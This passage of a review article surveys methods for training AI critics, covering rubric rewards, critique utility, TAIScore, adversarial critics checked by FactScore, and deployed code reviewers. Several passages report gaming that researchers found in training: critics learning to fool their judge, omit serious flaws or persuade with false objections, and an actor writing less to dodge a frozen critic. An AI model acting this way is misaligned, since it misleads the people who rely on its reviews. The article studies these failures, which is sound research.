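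The labels also help when every sampled critique leads to the wrong choice, which makes all the rewards zero and leaves the model with nothing to learn from. The system picks one failed critique and shows the model the rubric with its labels, but not which answer people preferred. If the model's new critique leads to the right choice, it replaces the failed one.

Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples. They continued to train the rubric writer on the rest by rewarding rubrics that score critiques with the right choice above those with the wrong one. They also reran the two earlier methods on the same base models, which gives the only direct comparison of all three. These are average scores on seven tests of preference prediction:

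| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Wang and colleagues | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

In these reruns, the earlier methods performed about as well as rewarding the choice alone. Wang and colleagues' method was at a disadvantage because it needs a human critique for every example, which limited it to 12,000 training examples. The other earlier method could use all 60,000, so its small effect is harder to attribute to a lack of data. Developers of a new method also have less reason to tune competing methods well. The gains from imitating human critiques seem to depend heavily on the setup, and no other team has yet shown whether EnGRICH's gains are more robust.

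EnGRICH's critiques improved with the Keypoint-F1 reward. When Li and colleagues trained the Gemma model without it, the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. By another measure, even the full method's critiques had an average F1 of only about 19% against human critiques. The two measures match claims by different rules, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

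### How reliable the judges are

All these scores depend on a model to judge whether two statements make the same point. This is a fairly easy task, and the results seem stable. When Wang and colleagues replaced the matching model with a stronger one, the scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). Both models could still make the same mistakes, but the 49 hand-labelled critiques also suggest that matching works reasonably well.

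Deciding whether an objection is valid, or whether it matters, is much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, judging proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

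The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The estimate for human experts is 77%, based on scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

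Some of the errors had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the rubric in their instructions advised against this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 reached 69%.

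The human labels are noisy. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time on pairs not selected for confidence. The 77% figure applies to pairs chosen for clear preferences. In the recorded discussions, common causes of disagreement were different expectations about what would work (23%), different views of what matters (21%) and misreading (17%). A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the schedule of 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every 15 proposals.

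TASTE doesn't involve critiques, and choosing between two research plans partly requires predicting how they will turn out. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model can match claims to a checklist. They are more relevant to MetaCritique, where a model writes the reference critique and so decides which problems matter.

The wording of the prompt can also greatly change how strict a judge is. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts, Llama-3.3-70B caught 5.4% of the weak proposals with a standard prompt and 55.6% with a harsher one. The harsher prompt also reduced the share of sound proposals it accepted from 100% to 74.4%. Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, but the result shows that a judge's error rate under one prompt may not apply to another.

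Model judges tend to favour their own writing, which would be a serious problem in a test where the same model writes the reference critique, grades the other critiques and also competes. A human-written checklist probably reduces this bias, because the judge only has to decide whether a point is on the list.

### Valid points that the human critique lacks

Human critiques are incomplete, however, and a critic that finds a real problem the human missed may lose credit for it. The methods treat such a point differently. In the example about the seasons, suppose a person wrote the reference critique and the critic first makes only three claims, leaving out the northern hemisphere. The table shows its score, and what happens when it adds that true point or a false one that isn't on the list either:

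| Scoring method | Three claims | With the new true point | With a new false point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique F1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| F1 of matches with the human critique | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keypoint-F1 (EnGRICH) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

MetaCritique is the only one of the three that separates the true point from the false one, because it checks whether each claim is true instead of whether a person also made it. But this requires a judge that can tell true claims from false ones, and such a judge is hardest to find for the obscure claims where one is most needed.

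Matching against the human critique treats both additions as errors. With the threshold of 0.5 from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the critique would lose its bonus if it added the true point. That method discards nitpicks before matching, so a minor extra point may not lower the score, but an important one the human missed still would.

Wang and colleagues' reward depends on where the new point appears in the list. Putting it at the top lowers the average precision in this example from 0.50 to 0.29, while putting it at the end changes nothing. A critic trained this way would learn to place its own discovery below the points people usually notice, even if the discovery is more serious.

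EnGRICH ignores everything outside the rubric, so it doesn't penalize new discoveries. It also doesn't penalize hallucinated problems unless they contradict a key point. Only the reward for the right choice discourages hallucinated problems, and a critique can contain several of them and still lead to the right choice.

If people overlooked problems at random, the omissions would mostly add noise, since a point missing from one human critique would appear in others. Systematic omissions are worse because a critic trained to agree with reviewers learns not to mention the types of flaw they rarely notice, which are the ones where it could help people most. Experts could check the unmatched claims before they are counted as errors. This should take less work than writing exhaustive critiques, but the experts would have to keep doing it as training changes what the critic claims.

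## 2025 to 2026: rewarding critics by what their critiques lead to

A critic can be trained by giving its critique to the actor, letting the actor revise its answer, and rewarding the critic if the revised answer is better. This requires no human critiques. It also rewards the critic for finding flaws that people overlook, if fixing them improves the answer, whereas a critic rewarded for agreeing with human critiques has little incentive to look for them. The critique must be usable, too, because a correct one earns no reward if the actor can't act on it.

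### Critique utility

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a training method called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). The critic writes four critiques of an answer, and the actor that wrote the answer writes five revisions for each critique. A judge compares each revision with the original answer twice, once in each order, to offset any preference for the first or second position.

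Each critique therefore receives ten verdicts, worth 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Their average, the critique utility, estimates the chance that a revision written with the critique will beat the original answer. For example, seven wins, two ties and one loss give a utility of (7 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.8.

Training makes critiques with high utility more likely, but limits how far the critic can move from its starting point. For each critique c, the target is

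log(new probability of c / old probability of c) = utility(c)/β − log Z

Here β is a number that sets how strongly utility counts, and Z is the average of e^(utility/β) over the four critiques. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over the critiques. With an invented β of 0.5, four critiques of the same answer would have these targets:

| Critique utility | Target change in probability |
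|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 1.65 |
| 0.6 | × 1.11 |
| 0.4 | × 0.74 |
| 0.2 | × 0.50 |

The main comparison is with critics trained on direct preferences between critiques. For these, the same judge model read two critiques of an answer and chose the better one, without seeing any revision. Yu and colleagues trained five critics each way on dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. They then had GPT-4 compare new revisions with the original answers. The results for Llama-3-8B as the critic were:

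| Source of the critique | Revisions preferred to the original | Revision quality (1–10) | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 72.6% | 5.97 | 54.4% |
| Untrained critic | 75.8% | 6.33 | 58.1% |
| Critic trained on preferences between critiques | 72.9% | 6.07 | 60.8% |
| Critic trained on critique utility | 84.3% | 6.62 | 71.0% |
| Untrained Llama-3-70B | 82.2% | 6.44 | 76.1% |

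RCO has an advantage in the first column, which measures nearly the same thing that RCO rewards. The mathematics scores are more independent because they come from an answer key, and RCO also beat direct preferences on those. The much larger untrained critic still scored higher than RCO in mathematics, perhaps because it could solve more of the problems itself.

Human evaluators compared the critiques and the revisions separately, on 200 answers. They preferred RCO's critiques to those of the critic trained on direct preferences by 38.0% to 29.5%, and preferred the resulting revisions by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27.0%. Against the untrained 70-billion-parameter critic, RCO's lead was larger for critiques (66.0% to 15.5%) than for revisions (43.0% to 23.5%). People's opinion of a critique therefore poorly predicted how much it would help. Yu and colleagues found that training on direct preferences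 tended to produce thorough critiques with vague suggestions, while RCO's critiques gave steps the actor could follow.

Critique utility counts how often a revision wins, but not by how much. Correcting one awkward sentence can earn as much as repairing the main argument. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains critics for AI agents, instead rewards the size of the improvement and gives more weight to improvements in answers that are already good. If scores run from 0 to 1, the reward for raising a score from s₀ to s₁ is approximately

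log((1 − s₀) / (1 − s₁))

The full formula adds a small constant to the numerator and denominator to avoid division by zero. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of 0.69, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 gives 0.06. This difference encourages the critic to look for subtle flaws in strong answers. It also magnifies scoring errors on those answers, so a judge that wrongly adds 0.05 to a score distorts the reward far more when the answer is nearly perfect than when it is poor.

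### Why a better revision doesn't prove that the critique was good

A capable actor may improve its answer without using the critique. In the RCO experiments, revisions written with no critique beat the original 72.6% of the time, and the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic raised this by only about 3 points. If a critic tells the actor to "improve the flow" of a story, and the actor notices by itself that the ending is missing and adds one, the vague critique receives full credit for the improvement.

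RCO reduces this problem by comparing critiques of the same answer. If the actor's own ability raises the utility of all four critiques by the same amount, the increase cancels out in the formula. But utility can't exceed 1, so when an actor improves nearly every answer it revises, good and useless critiques all score close to 1 and the critic has little to learn from.

The opposite error occurs when a critique is valid but the actor can't carry it out. Kim and colleagues give the example of a martial-arts story that was supposed to use calligraphy to shape its characters and themes. An 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a former rival and strengthening the mentor's role, and the actor did both. A 32-billion-parameter critic suggested redesigning the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue together. The actor picked up a few symbols but never connected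 the rival to the climax. A judge gave the larger critic's critique a higher score for quality (9.00 against 8.33) but a lower score for how well the actor followed it (3.50 against 8.75).

Kim and colleagues call this a reachability gap. They chose their four examples to illustrate it, so these don't show how common it is. The effect was smaller on average over 1,000 writing tasks. The 8-billion-parameter actor followed the larger critic's critiques slightly less well (−0.22 on a ten-point scale), but its revisions still improved slightly more (+0.09). Enlarging the actor instead raised the two scores by 1.00 and 0.31.

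How a critique reaches the actor can also matter. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,181 competition mathematics problems to teams made up of copies of one model. In one arrangement, a reviewer sent comments to a separate solver. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

| | Separate reviewer | Three peers |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
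| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repairs guided by a reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was more precise, but the solver usually kept its answer. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each critique in writing lowered final accuracy, while placing the critique directly in the solver's working context helped somewhat. The two arrangements also differ in who sees the answer and who approves it, so Yang and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to how the critique was delivered. The gap can't be due to a weaker solver, however, because every participant was the same model.

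### Revision rewards when there is an answer key

These problems can occur even when revisions are scored perfectly. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics on mathematics problems with known answers. Rewarding a critic only for the correctness of the revision still produced poor critics. Some became too conservative and encouraged the actor to keep its answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the researchers gave a larger reward for repairing wrong answers, the critic became too aggressive and persuaded the actor to change correct ones.

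Their solution trains the critic in two stages. The critic first earns rewards for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. It then earns rewards when its critiques lead to correct revisions. To preserve what the critic learned in the first stage, the second stage also includes a smaller reward for correct judgments and limits how much the critic can change. On a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter actor scored 45.7% without a critic, 53.9% with the better of two critics trained on revision outcomes alone, and 58.4% with the two-stage critic. The two-stage critic judged 85.2% of the original answers correctly, compared with 71.4% for the better outcome-trained critic.

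Xi and colleagues also checked whether successful revisions came from good critiques. They collected 600 critiques that had led the actor from a wrong answer to a right one, and GPT-4o, given the correct solutions, rated 93.3% of them as high quality. Few successful revisions in mathematics therefore seem to come from poor critiques, although the sample excluded critiques that failed to fix a wrong answer or made a correct one wrong.

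For summaries, the researchers replaced the answer key with a reward model. The critic had to predict the reward model's score for a summary and then help the actor raise it. The average score rose by 1.12 points with the trained critic and 0.25 with an untrained one. The researchers used the same reward model for training and evaluation, so the critic may partly have learned that model's quirks.

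### TAIScore

Kim and colleagues designed the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAIScore) for writing and research reports, where no answer key exists. Their judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the instruction, the original answer, the critique and the revision together. It rates four things from 1 to 10:

- *Validity*: whether the critique is specific, important, actionable and true to the answer.
- *Adherence*: whether the revision follows the critique.
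- *Targeted gain*: whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique addressed.
- *Faithfulness*: whether the critique and revision still serve the original instruction.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. This score is not an average of the four ratings, which serve as reasoning steps before the judge decides. The judge's prompt calls for a low score if the critique is vague or if the answer improved for unrelated reasons, and for a penalty if the revision becomes too long.

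Kim and colleagues compare TAIScore with two simpler rewards. The outcome-only reward asks whether the revision is better than the original and ignores the critique. The critique-only reward rates the critique and ignores the revision. If the judge follows its instructions, the three should treat typical cases as follows:

| What happens | Outcome only | Critique only | TAIScore |
|---|---|---|---|
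| The critique is vague, but the actor improves the answer by itself | High | Low | Low |
| The critique is valid, but the actor can't carry it out | Low | High | Low |
| The critique is valid, and the actor fixes the flaw | High | High | High |
| The critique is false, but convinces both the actor and the judge | High | High | High |

The critic learns through group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. The critic writes four critiques of one answer, and the actor revises that answer once for each. Training subtracts the group's mean from each critique's score and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 become about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so the first critique becomes more likely and the last less likely. Training compares each critique only with others of the same answer, which the same actor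 revises, so neither an easy answer nor a strong actor gives any of them an advantage.

The actor learns too. After the critic's update, the actor revises a new set of answers with the critic's help, and a judge that can't see the critiques picks the revisions that are better than the originals. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts, then makes the actor more likely to write something like the revision on its first attempt.

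In the full method, which Kim and colleagues call co-evolution, the critic and actor take turns training for three rounds. Each round uses 2,000 questions to update the critic and 2,000 pairs of answers to update the actor. They alternate because the actor's weaknesses change as it learns. It no longer needs some of the earlier advice and can make changes that were once too difficult.

### How much the critique itself contributes

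Before training the actor, Kim and colleagues measured how much different kinds of feedback helped it revise. They kept the original answers and the actor, Qwen3-8B, the same throughout. The answers began with an average of 72.33 points on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks that a model grades:

| Feedback | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | +1.01 |
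| A TAIScore critic's critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| Critique from an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic | +1.49 |
| Critique from a critic trained with the critique-only reward | +1.90 |
| Critique from a critic trained with the outcome-only reward | +2.11 |
| Critique from a critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

The actor achieved about a third of the 2.78-point gain without any critique. The rest depended on the critiques' content, since shuffling them among answers kept their style and length but produced the smallest gain. The untrained critic, 15 times the size of the trained one, added only about half a point to what the actor achieved alone.

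These controls give clearer evidence that critiques help than the 2022 direct-revision baseline did, but they don't account for the extra compute needed to write a critique.

The differences between critics shrank once the actor had trained on the revisions. The following scores are for answers that the trained actor wrote without any critique:

| Critic used in training the actor | WritingBench | Creative writing (HelloBench) | Key points covered in research reports |
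|---|---|---|---|
| None (original actor) | 72.33 | 39.14 | 71.93% |
| Untrained 120B | 75.41 | 50.93 | 73.46% |
| Critique-only reward | 75.18 | 49.75 | 74.19% |
| Outcome-only reward | 75.63 | 45.14 | 74.37% |
| TAIScore | 75.96 | 53.78 | 75.21% |
| TAIScore with co-evolution | 76.72 | 54.62 | 76.14% |

TAIScore came first in every column, but it beat the outcome-only reward on WritingBench by only 0.33 points. Kim and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.1 point for these scores, calculated from three sets of answers generated by the same trained model, so they don't capture how much the result would vary if the whole training process were repeated. The table also doesn't include an actor trained on revisions written without a critique, so we can't tell from it how much of the 3.63-point improvement from TAIScore depended on having a critic.

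Co-evolution adapts the critic to the new actor, but it also trains the actor in three rounds, each on revisions of its latest answers, instead of in one round on revisions of its earliest answers. The change to the actor's training might help even with a fixed critic. A control that updates only the actor between rounds would separate the two effects.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether a critic needs to train with the actor it will serve. They trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different actor, and then used each one to train Qwen3-8B. The critic that had trained with Qwen3-8B raised that model's WritingBench score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.29 for the one trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The untrained 120-billion-parameter critic had produced a gain of 3.08, so in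 this test a small trained critic outperformed it only when trained with the same actor it later served.

Human readers agreed with the ranking. Three university students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them, and the majority opinion decided each comparison:

| Comparison | First preferred | Tie | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIScore against the original actor | 42 | 5 | 3 |
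| TAIScore against the untrained 120B critic | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Co-evolution against TAIScore alone | 36 | 8 | 5 |

In each of the last two comparisons, one prompt had no majority. The preferences in these two are surprisingly strong, given that the corresponding WritingBench scores differ by less than a point. The students did not read the critiques, so their choices support the claim that the training improved the answers but don't directly test whether the critiques were accurate. They also did not compare TAIScore with the outcome-only reward, which would have been the best test of whether judging the whole revision process is worth the extra effort.

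### What still rests on judges

A model judge decides whether a weakness is real, whether the actor addressed it and whether the answer improved. In TAIScore, the same model also selects the revisions that the actor trains on. If the judge can't recognize a false objection, every part of the score can be wrong at once. Suppose a report correctly dates a treaty to 1987, but the critic gives the year as 1985 and the actor changes it. A judge that can't identify the correct year finds a specific complaint, a revision that follows it and an apparent correction, and gives a high score.

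To test whether the rewards depended on one judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, four for each of 200 prompts. The two judges agreed on a best critique for 89.5% of prompts, but this overstates their agreement because several critiques could tie for first place and any overlap counted. When both judges preferred one of two critiques, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings therefore don't reflect only gpt-oss-120B's preferences, though both models may favor objections that merely sound plausible.

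The test also used critiques from Qwen3-8B, not from the critic trained with TAIScore. A critic trained against one judge may learn to write critiques that fool that judge. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes this kind of failure in actors that write fiction. With a fixed judge and fixed criteria, the training reward nearly reached its maximum while the actor's win rate against the original model stopped improving. Co-evolution updates the critic and the actor but leaves the judge and its criteria unchanged.

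The choice of judge seems to matter fairly little in RCO. Yu and colleagues tried several judges for comparing the revisions, including the critic's own base model. Most led to a similar critique utility, between 82% and 84%, and only the least accurate judge led to clearly worse results. These tests measured whether another model preferred the revisions, but didn't check whether the criticisms were true.

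*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains by imitation instead of using a reward, but depends even more on a judge. One model writes grading criteria for a particular answer. A second takes one criterion at a time and writes a score, a reason for it, an instruction for revising the answer and a revised version. The instruction might be to insert a step applying the requirement that a number can't be negative, which is easier to carry out than a request for more rigour. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, and the researchers kept those on which two other models gave the same score.

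GPT-5 also graded the new versions, rating 73.2% as better than the original and 6.7% as worse. It judged each version only by the criterion that had prompted the rewrite, so a version that became clearer but introduced a factual error could count as an improvement. The questions mostly involved reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about essays.

Rewards based on revision can also discourage critics from reporting flaws that a human evaluator needs to know about. If a report's central argument fails and a weak actor can't repair it, the critic gets a higher reward for requesting a smaller change that the actor can make. That is sensible advice for the actor, but a person deciding whether to trust the report needs to know that the central argument fails. TAIScore's judge looks for important issues, but a critique can still score well without mentioning the worst one.

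### Letting an outside check settle the dispute

In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, 2025), the critic points to the place where the actor's answer is most likely to be wrong, instead of helping the actor revise it. An outside check then determines whether that part is wrong.

The method starts from a strict definition of success, under which an answer is good only if it meets every requirement. Let R equal 1 if the answer meets a certain requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The answer succeeds if the lowest R among all its requirements is 1, so finding a single failure is enough to reject it. Checking every requirement can be expensive or impossible, and the critic's job is to find the one that fails. In mathematical terms, the actor and the critic play a min-max game:

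max over actors, min over critics, of the average R

The actor tries to write answers that survive the critic's best objection, and the critic tries to find objections that succeed. Suppose a biography contains 25 claims, two of them false. Checking one claim at random would expose an error 8% of the time, while checking one chosen by a critic that could always spot a false claim would expose an error every time.

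In the main experiment, the actor wrote short biographies. The critic had to name the sentence with the clearest factual error, state the false claim in at most eight words and explain what was wrong. The example in its prompt was the claim that Albert Einstein was born in New York City. A program first checked that the sentence made the claim, so that the critic could not invent a mistake. FactScore, a tool that compares individual claims with Wikipedia, then checked whether the claim was true. If it was false, the critic earned 1 and the actor 0. If the objection failed, the actor earned 1 and the critic 0. Both models trained on these results with DPO.

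The researchers trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, they compared the method with one that checks every claim and one that relies on a fixed reward model:

| Method | True claims per biography | False claims | Share true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
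| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

Compared with training that checked every claim, RLAC used less than a fifth of the checks and produced biographies with a slightly higher share of true claims, but slightly fewer true claims in total. FactScore served as both the training check and the final test, so an error in FactScore or Wikipedia would affect both.

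The improvement depended on the outside check. When the researchers replaced its results with random ones, a smaller actor's share of true claims fell from 61.9% before training to 60.7% after it. With the real check, it rose to 81.7%. A version with a frozen critic reached 82.5%, but its biographies averaged only 17.8 true claims, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning. The actor had learned to avoid the frozen critic's objections by writing less.

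The critic that kept learning was still often wrong. By the sixteenth round, about 60% of the claims it challenged were true, compared with about 81% for the frozen critic. Precision tends to fall as training continues because the actor leaves fewer errors to find. False objections do little harm here because the check rejects them, but without it they would waste much of a reader's time. The check also covers only the challenged claim, so the critic can be rewarded even when its explanation of why the claim is false is faulty.

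In a second experiment, the critic wrote test inputs meant to break the actor's code. A program ran each input on the actor's solution and a reference solution, and counted different outputs as a failure. The reference solutions came from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model the best-scoring actor started from, and the researchers kept only those that did well on existing tests. After training, that actor averaged 56.6 on several coding benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for a method that ran all the existing test cases during training. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, while the other method ran about 7.86 million.

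When a critic's job is to guide a revision, running the product can also provide a check. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) applies this to web pages. In one case, the critic noticed that a voting page revealed the results too early and that a missing identifier kept votes from being recorded. After the actor fixed both problems, the page passed two checks it had failed. Pages with the longest critiques averaged 54.0 after revision, compared with 38.5 for those with the shortest. The pattern was weaker or irregular for critics trained with other objectives, so length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, although the researchers did not control for length.

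Many criticisms of an essay can't be checked this way. A program can look up Einstein's birthplace, but not whether an argument is persuasive or an ending fits the story. If a language model judged these criticisms instead, the critic could again win by persuading the judge. The RLAC paper says its method should extend to stories and scientific writing, but its experiments covered only biographies and code. Even factual criticism was limited in the biography experiment, because the critic could challenge only what the text contained. It couldn't object that a biography left out the person's most important work.

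## 2025: code reviewers in daily use, and the choice of precision over recall

OpenAI paid people to read CriticGPT's comments, but programmers at work can ignore a critic or switch it off. In September 2025, OpenAI added a trained code reviewer to Codex, its coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes lessons from building and deploying it. Maja Trębacz had earlier devised Force Sampling Beam Search for CriticGPT.

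The reviewer comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared collection of code, called a repository. Colleagues usually review the changes before anyone merges them. By October 2025, Codex was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

### Why precision came first

Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because they expected developers to bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, and developers who do that miss its correct warnings too.

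Other companies report similar experiences. According to OpenAI, engineers at Datadog, which makes monitoring software, ignored earlier AI reviewers because their suggestions were often shallow or noisy. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, published in March 2026, explains that the company first aimed for thoroughness but later found that developers preferred fewer, more important comments. Its Copilot reviewer now makes no comment in 29% of reviews, an outcome that Force Sampling Beam Search cannot produce.

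Independent evidence that noise does harm is weaker. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests written by AI agents. Developers merged 45.2% of those that only bots had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. In 60.2% of the 98 abandoned pull requests with only bot reviews, no more than 30% of the comments contained keywords for serious problems such as crashes or security flaws. But the researchers did not calculate this share for merged pull requests, so noise may have been just as common in those. People may also choose to review the more promising changes, which would raise the merge rate for human-reviewed pull requests.

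### When a comment is worth posting

Trębacz and colleagues express their aim as an expected value. The reviewer should look for comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the cost of a false alarm. The value is then pS − V − (1 − p)F. It is positive when p(S + F) is greater than V + F, so a comment is worth posting when p is above

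(V + F) / (S + F)

Here are three invented cases, with costs in minutes of a developer's time:

| Comment | S | V | F | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 15/70 = 0.21 |
| A confusing name | 8 | 5 | 10 | 15/18 = 0.83 |
| A typo in a private notebook | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15/12 = 1.25 |

The reviewer should mention the serious bug even if it is probably wrong, but should mention the confusing name only if it is fairly sure. It should never mention the typo, because reading the comment is more trouble than leaving the typo in. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example of a correct comment that does more harm than good.

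The rule requires good estimates of both severity and correctness. If a reviewer mistakes a problem worth 8 minutes for one worth 60, it will post a comment with only a 50% chance of being right, although the proper threshold is 83%. CriticGPT sometimes exaggerated severity in this way. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, which introduced a separate security reviewer in March 2026, reports that over-reported severity fell by more than 90% during testing and false positives by more than 50%. These are relative reductions, so they don't show how many false positives remained.

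Each false alarm can also do more harm as false alarms accumulate, because readers start to skip later comments. If F rises from 10 to 40, the threshold for the serious bug rises from 0.21 to 0.45.

Checking a comment can also take a long time. In a talk that is also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned only after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. If V is 60 in the first case, the threshold is 1, and the comment isn't worth posting unless the bug would take up more than an hour. A reviewer can lower V by supplying evidence, such as a failing test.

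### From short programs to whole repositories

CriticGPT received a question and one short program. Many later reviewers received only the diff, the list of lines that a pull request adds or removes, perhaps with a little surrounding code. This makes review quick, but the problem may lie outside the diff.

Suppose a search function is changed to return nothing, instead of an empty list, when it finds no results. The change looks harmless in the diff, but a program in another file loops over the results and will now crash. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to guess whether such a program exists. A reviewer with the whole repository can search for every call to the function, and if it can also run code, it can run a search that finds no results and see the crash.

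The Codex reviewer reasons at length before commenting and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), compares the stated purpose of a pull request with what the code does. To test it, experienced engineers rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects for correctness and importance. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the repository and the ability to run code helped it catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further. Trębacz cautioned that the engineers found it very hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

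GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* reports that new search and reading tools raised the cost of reviews and reduced the number of useful comments in internal tests. The instructions that came with the tools suited a general coding assistant, so the reviewer browsed widely and filled its context with irrelevant files. GitHub rewrote the instructions to make the reviewer start from the diff, form a specific question, and read only the code needed to answer it. Reviews then cost about 20% less than with the old tools, at about the same quality.

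Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then verify them before posting. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, so a second check to remove false alarms can require a lot of computation.

### Steering by written instructions

With CriticGPT, a developer traded precision for recall by changing the length bonus in the search, but Codex users can do this with plain-language instructions. Trębacz and colleagues tested instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Changing the instruction moved the reviewer along a precision-recall curve. The right setting depends on the code, so a team might want every suspicion about its payment system reported but almost no comments on a prototype.

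Instructions can also give the reviewer knowledge that isn't in the code. Teams put standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md, and in July 2026 OpenAI explained how to use the same file for review rules. A rule might require every database query to filter by customer, which an experienced colleague would know but a newcomer would not. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's controlled test, such rules raised the share of project-specific issues the reviewer caught from 58% to 98%. This mainly shows that the reviewer can apply rules it is given, not that it can find bugs no rule anticipates.

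*SGCR* (2025) found that written specifications also led developers to adopt more review comments. On a Java project in commercial use, developers adopted 42% of the comments from a reviewer with specifications. The reported relative gain of 90.9% implies a rate of about 22% for the same model without them.

### Why a training critic should differ from one that people use

Developers can also use a critic to provide the reward when they train a model to write code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this critic should be separate from the one users see.

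During training, no person has to read the comments, so V is close to zero, and a false alarm usually matters less than a missed bug. With V at 0 and F at 2, the threshold for the serious bug in the example falls from 0.21 to 2/62, or about 0.03, so the critic can flag almost anything suspicious. It can also receive extra information about the task, so it can enforce instructions exactly without guessing what the developer intended. A critic in daily use often has only an incomplete description and must avoid assuming too much.

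RLAC could likewise tolerate a critic that was often wrong, because a program checked its objections.

False alarms can still do harm during training, because a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive critic may write overcautious or oddly styled code that frustrates users. Trębacz and colleagues report no experiment comparing one shared critic with two separate ones, so their argument for separate critics rests on their experience and the difference in harm between the two uses.

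### What the deployment figures show

Trębacz and colleagues report four main figures:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Pull requests written entirely by Codex on which the reviewer commented | Whether the comments were right, and what the reviewer missed |
| 46% | Comments on those pull requests that led the author to change the code | Whether the change fixed a real problem |
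| 53% | Comments on human-written pull requests that led to a change | The same, and whether the two sets of code are comparable |
| Over 80% | Positive reactions, as a share of all reactions | What people who did not react thought |

The first figure is a share of pull requests and the second is a share of comments, so multiplying them doesn't give the share of Codex's pull requests that the reviewer improved.

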